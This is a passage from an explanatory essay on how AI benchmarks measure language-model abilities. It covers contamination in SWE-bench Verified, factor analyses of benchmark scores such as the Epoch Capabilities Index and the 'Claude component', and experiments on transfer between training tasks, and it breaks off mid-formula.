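# Benchmark design for contingent capabilities: what goes unmeasured and how tests steer model development

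## Benchmarks, abilities and the training of language models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish long tables of benchmark scores with each release. Google's table for its Gemini 3 model covered nineteen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress. Customers use the scores to choose between models, and the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model poses a systemic risk, as the researcher Anka Reuel points out in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*

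No table of benchmark results covers everything a model might do, and how much this matters depends on how far training for one ability improves others. A capability is *contingent* when a model gets better at it only if its developer trains for it, because other training helps little. If many capabilities are contingent, each needs its own test, and developers may not train for those that have none.

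DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its two kinds of neural network, one to evaluate board positions and one to select moves. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* that the program first learned plausible moves from games between human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. It became superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. DeepMind later generalised the training method in AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone. Only the method carried over between games, so AlphaZero had to learn chess from scratch, with no head start from its skill at Go.

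GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), followed the other pattern. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Researchers at the time usually trained such a model further on thousands or tens of thousands of examples of each task they cared about, but GPT-3 had no such further training. A user described the task in words, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the same model translated, answered questions, unscrambled words and did three-digit arithmetic. On some datasets it came close to the best systems trained for the task, but on others it struggled.

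Today's models appear to follow GPT-3's pattern, since one model now writes software, solves mathematics problems and drafts letters, but Epoch AI warns that this appearance is a poor guide. Scores could rise together because one underlying ability governs them all (the deep account) or because developers work separately on many unrelated abilities at once (the contingent account), and a table of rising scores would look much the same either way.

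The number of tests an evaluator needs depends on how much training on one ability improves others. Suppose a hundred abilities matter to users. If training on any one of them improved all the others, an evaluator could test five or six, mostly to average out the noise, and infer the rest. If it improved none of the others, the same five or six tests would leave more than ninety abilities unknown. Real models presumably fall somewhere in between.

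### What a score stands for

Here, a *capability* is something a model can do when properly prompted and equipped, while a *score* is its result on one benchmark, usually the share of tasks it got right. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that most AI evaluation treats scores as if they were capabilities. The paper defines a capability as a disposition, a property that consists in what would happen under certain conditions. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, and an engineer measures its fragility by finding the force that breaks it. Similarly, an evaluator would measure arithmetic ability by lengthening the numbers or adding steps and recording how the chance of a correct answer falls. In the paper's notation, the target is $p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$, the probability of a behaviour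 $v$ given the properties of the task, $\pi$, and the fixed properties of the model, $\theta$. The evaluator measures this by varying $\pi$ while keeping the model the same.

A benchmark average reduces that whole curve to one number for one particular mix of problems. Readers can't tell from it whether the model failed on large numbers, long chains of steps or something else. Scores are still most of the available evidence, and the standard is demanding. Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows which features of a mathematics problem make it hard for a language model.

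A *propensity* is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it could do. Voudouris and colleagues distinguish capabilities, where success varies with difficulty, from propensities, where it varies with incentives. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, also model the two with differently shaped curves. In a standard model from psychometrics, the probability of success on a task is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. More ability therefore never lowers the probability of success. A propensity, however, can be too strong as well as too weak, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which makes success likely only in a middle band.

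Their example is a model that has to pick the pot with more money in it. The red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101. The comparison is easy, but even a slight preference for red would make the model choose wrongly. If the blue pot held $200, the same preference would not change its choice.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models makes the same distinction. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists fourteen capabilities, such as long-horizon planning, and a separate set of ten propensities, such as the tendency to "hallucinate" (state falsehoods as fact). Capabilities and propensities are sometimes hard to tell apart. A model that gives a wrong answer when it should have answered "I don't know" may be unable to detect that its answer is unreliable, or may be able to detect this and guess anyway.

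SWE-bench Verified, a standard measure of programming ability for a year and a half, shows that a score can both understate and overstate the capability it stands for. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. In about 82 of them (59.4 per cent), they found faults that made a pass extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable human. One set of tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, and so failed sound repairs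 that used another name. A flawless programmer who could not guess such details might have scored about 84 per cent on the full benchmark.

The same benchmark also overstated models' abilities. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem statement did not explicitly request, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. This is *contamination*, the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in the training data. Every leading model that OpenAI probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text word for word on at least some tasks. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly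 reflected exposure to the test, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

### How the set-up and the age of a test affect it

The definition of a capability contains the words "properly prompted and equipped" because a language model is never tested on its own. It runs inside a *harness*, which many researchers call a scaffold: the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can use. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that prompts and other details of the set-up can change the final result. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, one model scored between 74 and 80 per cent depending on the configuration, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. That spread is as large as half a year of progress on SWE-bench Verified. Computing resources also affect scores. When Anthropic ran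 the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different resource limits, with the same model, harness and tasks, success rates rose as the limits loosened.

Benchmarks also lose their usefulness through *saturation*, when leading models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index $\exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical noise expected in that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the noise. The paper estimates the noise cautiously, as if a test had only the square root of its real number of questions. On a test of 1,000 questions where the leader scores 92 per cent and the fifth model 90, the index is about 0.93, well inside the paper's highest saturation band.

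In a study of 60 benchmarks, nearly half were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. The study distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models have similar scores below the ceiling, since a new training method may widen the gaps again. The two are hard to distinguish in practice because the study's index treats the best score so far as the ceiling.

Developers tend to drop tests that are no longer useful. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without reported scores on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but adds that developers may also omit scores for reasons of cost or strategy. An ability can therefore go unmeasured because developers dropped its test, as well as because no test ever existed.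 Dropping a test is harmless if models have mastered the ability, but less so if they have only learned to answer that test's questions.

### Where developers choose what to train

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which a language model acquires its abilities. In *pre-training*, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio over weeks or months and learns a broad base of information. Developers filter and balance this material, but they choose it in bulk, and nobody specifically decided to teach most of what the model learns from it.

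*Post-training* is more deliberate, because developers refine the pre-trained model for particular uses. They may train it on examples from one field, such as a large collection of radiological images, or use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a program that checks the answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains by early 2026 were coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

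The unit of this work is the *RL environment*, a task with an automatic or model-based grader, in which a model learns by trial and reward. An environment for program repair might contain a broken program and a set of tests. The model attempts the repair many times, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a pass. Before any of this can happen, someone has to decide that program repair is worth the money and build the environment. Developers now invest heavily in such environments. An environment has nearly the same parts as a benchmark. The main difference is that its grades are used to train the model rather than to report its performance.

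If nobody builds an environment for an ability, its development depends on *transfer*, the improvement on one task that results from training on another. If a model practises only program repair and afterwards writes better proofs, the gain in proofs is transfer. Transfer may be strong between one pair of tasks and absent between another. Developers rarely disclose their training data in full, so when a model does well on an unusual task, outsiders often cannot tell whether the skill transferred from other tasks or the developer trained for it directly.

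### The argument in four steps

The case for worrying about contingent capabilities runs as follows.

1. Transfer between many tasks is weak.
2. Benchmarks omit abilities that matter.
3. Developers direct their effort towards what benchmarks measure.
4. Therefore, unmeasured abilities fall behind.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If transfer were strong, unmeasured abilities would improve along with measured ones, whatever developers were aiming at. If benchmarks covered every ability that matters, no important ability would fall behind for lack of measurement. And if a developer trained for abilities that no benchmark scores, perhaps because customers kept complaining about them, it could maintain those abilities even without transfer.

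Here, an ability "falls behind" when it is worse than the developer could have made it by trying. This excludes abilities that no current method can produce, since their absence is not due to neglect. Each premise can be true of some abilities and false of others, so the argument may hold for only some of what models do. The following sections examine each premise, beginning with transfer.

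## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI measured this by ranking models on each benchmark and comparing the rankings in pairs. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks (15, according to Epoch AI's newsletter), the median correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only slightly lower, 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and programming.

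The correlation between benchmark scores seems at first to count against the idea that capabilities are contingent. If mathematics and programming each needed their own training, one might expect some models to be good at mathematics and others at programming.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the agreement between benchmarks to combine results from 41 of them into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The main obstacle is that models are rarely tested on the same benchmarks. Developers stop running old benchmarks once they saturate, and nobody runs every new benchmark on old models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations.

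They assume that each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$, and that the score depends on the gap between the two:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

This is the psychometric formula for the chance of answering a question correctly, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single question. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores climb as capability grows, and a benchmark with a steep slope soon saturates. On the paper's scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 (at high reasoning effort) has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, the formula predicts scores of 39 per cent for GPT-4o and 79 per cent for GPT-5.

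Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues start with the same values for every model and every benchmark, and a computer adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models that took several tests make it possible to compare models that have none in common. Suppose an old model took tests A and B, a newer one took B and C, and the newest took C and D. The old and newest models share no test, but the middle model's scores show how much harder C is than B, which puts all three models on one scale.

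Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the units are arbitrary and only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the scale of the public index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. When the index came out, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that time horizon.

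A single number per model predicts benchmark scores quite well. The predictions account for an average of 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues assume for simplicity that models have just one capability, but they say outright that this assumption is false.

The index also includes only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, which excludes AlphaGo. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value even if it is excellent in its own field. Developers meant nearly every model in the data to be good at many things, which limits what the agreement between benchmarks can show.

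### Principal component analysis and the Claude component

Ho and colleagues assumed a single dimension. Principal component analysis can show how many dimensions a table of scores has.

The analyst starts with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and usually rescales the columns so that they all have the same average and the same spread. Next comes a weight for each benchmark. Multiplying a model's scores by the weights and adding them up gives one number per model. The *first principal component* is the set of weights that spreads the models out as much as possible:

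$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \sum_i (x_i \cdot w)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the row of scores for model $i$, and the condition $\|w\|=1$ stops the analyst from increasing the spread just by choosing bigger weights. The same procedure gives the second component, which must also be at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance (the spread of the scores), and the shares add up to 100 per cent.

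When two tests correlate at 0.8, the first principal component is the sum of the two scores, which is high for models that are good at both tests, and it accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. The second is the difference between the scores, which is large for models that are much better at one test than the other, and it accounts for the remaining 10 per cent.

Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so analysts often run a *parallel analysis*. They compute the components of random tables of the same shape and keep only the components of the real data that are larger than the random ones.

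Greg Burnham did all this for Epoch AI in late 2025, with the data behind the index. The first component held about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even: among the benchmarks that made up most of it, they ran from 0.30 for GPQA-Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The second component was only just larger than chance would produce, and the rest looked like noise. These benchmarks had the largest weights in the second component:

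| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer through its screen | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer through its screen | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Judging simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
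| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

Burnham first thought the component described a model that is good at *agentic* tasks, which require many actions with software tools, and bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. A colleague looked at the list and said it was Claude, Anthropic's model family. The five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest all came from OpenAI, so the component could equally be called the difference between two companies. It does not simply separate strong models from weak ones, because the lowest five included both GPT-5 and the far weaker GPT-4o-mini.

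The result depends on how Burnham prepared the data. Burnham kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and used the best score where a model had several reasoning settings. Many scores were still missing. Burnham estimated each one by averaging the scores of the five most similar models, with more weight on the closest. The averaging used a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. This is a normal way to handle missing data, but it probably makes the scores look more regular than they are, because a model that would have scored unusually on a missing test is assigned a score close to those of similar models.

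### Two explanations of the same table

Burnham offers two explanations for the size of the first component, the deep account and the contingent account. In the deep account, developers can only raise one underlying ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In the contingent account, the many abilities are orthogonal, meaning that the work needed to improve one is unrelated to the work needed to improve another. Models still improve at all of them because customers want models that do many things and developers put in the work for each.

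The accounts lead to different expectations about progress. If the deep account is right, a developer that raises the general ability also gets gains on tasks it never considered. If the contingent account is right, then, in Burnham's words, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". Progress could still be broad and fast, but only as long as developers can keep funding it.

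A small calculation shows why a table of scores can't tell the two apart. Imagine a large number of developers with one model each, and three or more skills that are completely unrelated, so that training for one does nothing for any other. Let the score on test $i$ be

$$s_i = E + u_i$$

where $E$ is the developer's overall spending, which it spreads evenly over all the skills, and $u_i$ is any extra or missing effort on skill $i$. Developers differ a lot in overall spending (variance 4) and less in how they favour particular skills (variance 1 for each skill, independent of everything else). The score on any test then has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. Two tests have only $E$ in common, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is 4/5 = 0.8.

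For $n$ tests that all correlate at $r$, the first principal component explains $(1 + (n-1)r)/n$ of the variance. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.8, it explains (1 + 9 × 0.8)/10 = 82 per cent. The other nine components explain 2 per cent each, so an analyst using parallel analysis would discard them as noise and report one strong general factor, even though nothing transfers between any two skills.

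In the deep account, $E$ is instead a general ability and $u_i$ stands for the quirks of test $i$. This relabeling leaves the table of correlations unchanged, so a larger sample or a better statistical method wouldn't distinguish the two accounts. They differ in what would happen if a developer doubled its effort on one skill and left the others alone, an experiment that no leaderboard contains. All ten scores would go up in the deep account, but only one would in the contingent account.

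Epoch AI's correlations fit the same scheme if developers also favour whole categories. Treating its medians as ordinary correlations gives a rough estimate of how the variance in a typical benchmark's scores divides: about 68 per cent is common to all benchmarks, 11 per cent is common only to its category, and 21 per cent is specific to that benchmark. In mathematics, the 11 per cent could reflect developers' budgets for the subject or mathematical skill on top of a general ability.

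Psychologists have had this argument about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests are correlated and proposed a general intelligence, *g*, to explain the correlations. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a cause. One can accept *g* as a summary of the correlations without accepting that it causes them. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations arise if tests draw on overlapping samples of many small processes. According to mutualism, a more recent theory, separate abilities help one another grow.

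These theories allow for a possibility between Burnham's two accounts. If abilities overlap or help one another, there can be plenty of transfer without a single underlying ability. The argument about neglect depends on transfer being weak, and refuting the deep account would not establish that. Krakauer also lists causes of correlation in language models that don't apply to people. The models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers optimise them against known benchmarks.

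### The effect of release dates

Scores on different benchmarks rise together partly because the benchmarks compare models released years apart. Epoch AI points out that METR's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order, so benchmarks that cover many years tend to correlate strongly with each other. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks might well disagree about which of those models is better.

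On five benchmarks and 19 models, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in scores. To remove the trend over time, Krakauer subtracted from each score what one would expect of a model released on that date, then repeated the analysis. The first component's share fell to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive. Models that scored higher than expected for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

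In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) ran a similar analysis on a leaderboard from July 2026, using the 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance. In a related analysis, the main factor tracked release date closely, and adjusting for the date lowered its share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of that fall is very uncertain because there were so few configurations, and its 95 per cent interval includes zero.

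Something other than time therefore seems to make the scores correlate, but it needn't be a general ability. Two developers that release models in the same month can have very different budgets, and in the calculation above that difference is part of $E$. Removing the date may also remove too much, because the trend includes real improvement. Newer models come with better data and training methods, as Zhu notes, and some of the resulting improvement may be the general kind that the deep account describes.

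### How many abilities the factor studies find

Several of these studies use *factor analysis*, which is related to principal component analysis. It divides each score into a part that comes from abilities shared between tests and a part specific to one test, such as the effect of an odd answer format. In the equation $x = Lf + e$, $x$ is the set of scores, $f$ is a small number of shared factors, $L$ is the weights on those factors, called loadings, and $e$ is the test-specific part. Principal component analysis has no $e$, so test-specific effects end up in the components.

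Early studies disagreed about how many factors underlie benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three in the scores of 29 models, and called them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. In the same year, David Ilić reported a single general factor. In 2024, Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance, along with a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found were not independent. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

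Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that such general factors were measuring model size. Developers choose a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), and that number affects performance on almost everything. People have no close equivalent. Kearns collected the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the common variance, and models' scores on that factor rose with their size.

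Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities" model. Unlike the earlier model, it lets each ability depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters and assumes an S-shaped rather than a straight-line relation between ability and score. The dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the common variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by model size.

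The thesis's own comparisons make that hard to accept. A version with the S-shaped relation but without size split almost identically, into 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the change in the shape of the curve seems to have broken up the general factor. The three factors also start to rise at successively larger model sizes, with simple counting first and keeping track of many steps last, so they may partly separate easy puzzles from hard ones. The structured model predicted scores on held-out puzzles better on average than a rival method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.

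The number of factors a study reports also depends on its rule for deciding which to keep. Zhu used a strict rule and kept one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a single factor, which explains 75 per cent of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues (2026), whose work Zhu reviews, used a looser rule on 44 benchmarks and found eight. The percentages of variance are also hard to compare, because they depend on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component explains 75 per cent of the variance with two tests but only 51 per cent with forty.

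Testing predictions avoids the need to choose a rule. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors raised this to 81 per cent. Three factors did better than the average with linear methods, which predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore leaves something out, but not very much for the models and tests on that leaderboard.

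### Abilities that leave no trace in the correlations

The ADeLe Team, whose own method rates how much each task demands of 18 abilities chosen in advance, objects to this whole line of research. Factor analysis works on differences between test-takers, so no factor will appear for an ability that every model in the sample has or that every model lacks. It therefore needs a stable, varied population and a varied set of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling suitable tests for people, whose abilities have much the same structure from one generation to the next. AI models change every few months, and the team complains that Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

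A four-axis extension of the Epoch index, fitted in August 2026 to scores from groups of people as well as models, shows how much the choice of test-takers matters. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the reverse, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. The extension gives each test-taker four abilities: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, agentic work, and the question-answering that older benchmarks tested. It predicts scores much better than a single number does. The four axes are plausible, but the scores alone don't determine them. Only 6 per cent of the table is filled in, and repeated runs settled on different sets of axes until the analysts added assumptions (for example, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything).

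The ADeLe Team also finds it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their performance is "jagged", with surprising failures next to impressive successes. This part of the objection is weaker. In the calculation with ten tests, one component accounted for 82 per cent of the variance, but a fifth of the variance in each test was unique to that test. A model can therefore score well above its general level on one test and well below it on another.

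The missing differences are a more serious problem for anyone worried about neglect. Suppose no developer trains for some ability, and training on other abilities doesn't improve it. If no benchmark tests it, the table has no column for it. If a benchmark does test it, all the models do badly, and the differences between their scores are mostly noise. Either way, the general factor looks as strong as before. These studies are therefore worst at detecting the abilities most likely to be contingent and neglected.

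### How much the Claude component supports the contingent account

If the strict deep account is right, developers can improve only a model's general level, so none could make a model that is especially good at agentic work for its level. A lasting Claude profile would therefore be evidence against that account. Burnham's analysis alone is weak statistical evidence for such a profile, because the component was borderline, but other analyses of Epoch AI's data show the same pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which requires a model to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

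Epoch AI has since checked the pattern on newer models. Its method, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculates each model's capability using only the benchmarks from one field. A model that scores 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well in mathematics as would be expected of a model that scores 160 overall. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models in most generations, including recent ones, have scored higher in software than overall. They have scored lower in mathematics, but that gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores.

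These checks all draw on much the same collection of scores, so they are not independent of one another. Many of the scores come from groups outside Epoch AI that ran the models in different harnesses, which could explain part of the pattern. But the pattern has lasted across several generations of models and matches what Anthropic is known for, so it is probably real.

The implications for transfer are less clear. Burnham thinks Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and that without a separate investment in advanced mathematics its models did not become exceptional at it. Burnham calls this "a bit of evidence" for the contingent account, but it depends on a guess about where Anthropic put its effort, which outsiders can't observe. A negative weight on a mathematics benchmark means only that Claude models did worse on it than their general level would suggest. Their mathematics could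 still have improved along with their coding. A gap of a point or so is small next to the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The closing of the mathematics gap is consistent with either explanation. Anthropic may have started to train harder for mathematics, as the contingent account suggests, or its models may have reached a level where practice at coding helps with proofs. The field-by-field scores also can't show whether models have improved equally fast at mathematics and software, because Epoch AI scales all of these scores to rise at the same pace as the general index.

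The Claude component is thus decent evidence against the strict deep account, but weak evidence for the strict contingent one. It is equally consistent with training for code improving mathematics a good deal, though less than training for mathematics would. Burnham thinks developers' spending on specialised data may be stronger evidence. A company would have less reason to buy RL environments for one industry after another if practice in one carried over to the rest. But it might buy them even if transfer were excellent. Finding out how well training transfers requires experiments that train a model on one task and measure the change on others.

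## How far training on one task improves performance on others

An experiment on transfer needs two copies of the same model. The researcher trains one copy on task A and the other on task B, then tests both on B. The *transfer ratio* from A to B is the first copy's improvement divided by the second's:

$$T(A \to B) = \frac{\text{gain on } B \text{ after training on } A}{\text{gain on } B \text{ after the same amount of training on } B}$$

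A ratio of 1 means that practising A helped with B as much as practising B itself. A ratio of 0 means that practising A did not help, and a negative ratio means that it made the model worse at B. Dividing by the gain from direct practice is necessary because some scores are much easier to raise than others. A gain of five points is large if direct practice brings six, and small if it brings fifty. On the deep account most ratios should be close to 1, and on the contingent account most should be close to 0.

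Few researchers report the ratio itself, but several publish the gains needed to work it out.

### Mathematics, science, logic and puzzles

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba that had been pre-trained but not post-trained. Each copy practised on 5,000 problems from one field. The logic problems were all "knights and knaves" problems, in which the solver works out which speakers always tell the truth and which always lie, while the puzzles came in 36 kinds. The copy wrote eight answers to each problem, and reinforcement learning made answers like the correct ones more likely.

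Training on any of the tasks improved mathematics, but logic and puzzle scores improved mainly with training on their own data. Scores on MATH-500 rose by 25.7 points after training on mathematics and by 18.2 to 24.2 points after training on other tasks. Training on knights and knaves problems raised the logic score from 21 to 98 per cent, while other training added at most 13 points. Training on puzzles raised the puzzle score from 2 to 29 per cent, while other training added less than 4 points.

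Dividing each gain by the gain from direct practice gives these transfer ratios:

| Trained on | Tested on mathematics | Tested on science | Tested on logic | Tested on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Science | 0.81 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Logic | 0.94 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Puzzles | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

The table is far from symmetric. Training on logic improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did (0.94), but training on mathematics did little for logic (0.12). A rise in a model's mathematics score is therefore very weak evidence that it has also improved at logic.

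Small differences between the ratios are not meaningful, because the scores are noisy. At the first training step, when the four copies were still almost identical, their scores on MATH-500 ranged from 36.4 to 41.8 per cent, a spread equal to a fifth of the gain from direct practice.

The science ratios are probably too high. They come from GPQA, where guessing among the four options scores 25 per cent on average. The copies started at about 10 per cent, presumably because they failed to give answers in the required form. Those trained on mathematics and logic finished at 20 and 22 per cent, still below guessing, so their gain may come mostly from learning to pick an option.

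The logic ratios may be too low, for a different reason. All the logic problems are of one type, so a model that practises them can learn a single procedure and get nearly everything right. Puzzle practice added 12.8 points in logic, a respectable gain that looks small only next to the 76.6 points from direct practice. The puzzle column is better evidence of weak transfer, because the test covers 36 kinds of puzzle and the other three kinds of training barely changed the scores.

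Training on a second field can also undo what a model learned from the first. A copy that trained on science and then on mathematics scored 25.4 per cent in science, against 38.3 for one that trained on science alone. A copy that trained in the opposite order scored slightly higher than both, at 40.8 per cent. A copy trained on a shuffled mixture of mathematics, science and logic problems scored higher in science and logic than copies trained on those fields alone, and only a little lower in mathematics. But a mixture protects only the fields it includes, so an ability for which nobody has written training problems could decline while the developer works on others.

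### Questions with and without a checkable answer

A program can check the answers in all four of those fields, but it can't check the answers to much of what people ask a chatbot. For those requests, developers usually train with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of several answers people would prefer. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training, again on Qwen3-4B-Base, with 5,000 prompts each. The study trained one copy on competition mathematics with an automatic checker, and another on open-ended conversation with a reward model, without giving it any correct answers.

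The conversation copy did almost as well at mathematics as the mathematics copy. Both started at 71.6 per cent on MATH-500. The conversation copy reached 79.2 and the mathematics copy 79.8, a transfer ratio of 0.93. Transfer from mathematics to conversation was about half as strong. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, conversation training raised the win rate from 4.3 to 61.2 per cent and mathematics training raised it to 29.9, a ratio of 0.45. With a model twice the size, the ratios were 0.90 and 0.43.

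The ratio also depends on which test is used to measure the skill. On Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended answers, mathematics training produced 0.71 of the gain from conversation training instead of 0.45. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, conversation training produced 0.61 of the gain from mathematics training in the smaller model and more than the full gain in the larger one.

The two copies differed in both their prompts and their grading, so Yin and colleagues varied these separately. Grading the mathematics problems with the reward model barely improved conversation, raising the AlpacaEval win rate from 29.9 to 34.3 per cent. Competition problems give a preference model little to reward beyond the right answer. On a broader set of questions from the web, the same change raised the win rate from 35.1 to 47.8 per cent. Good open-ended answers therefore required both suitable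 prompts and a grader that could assess quality. A model trained only on checkable tasks would still gain a fair amount of conversational skill, but far less than it could have.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Experiments like these follow one model through training, but training can also be used to compare finished models more fairly. The models on a leaderboard have had different amounts of practice for each test, and outsiders rarely know how much. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such practice "training on the test task". Unlike contamination, it doesn't require the test's own questions. A developer might add exercises in the same format to the pre-training data, or choose the data mixture that leads to the best benchmark score.

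They took 56 models and asked how much better the newer ones were for the same computing power. The regression was

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

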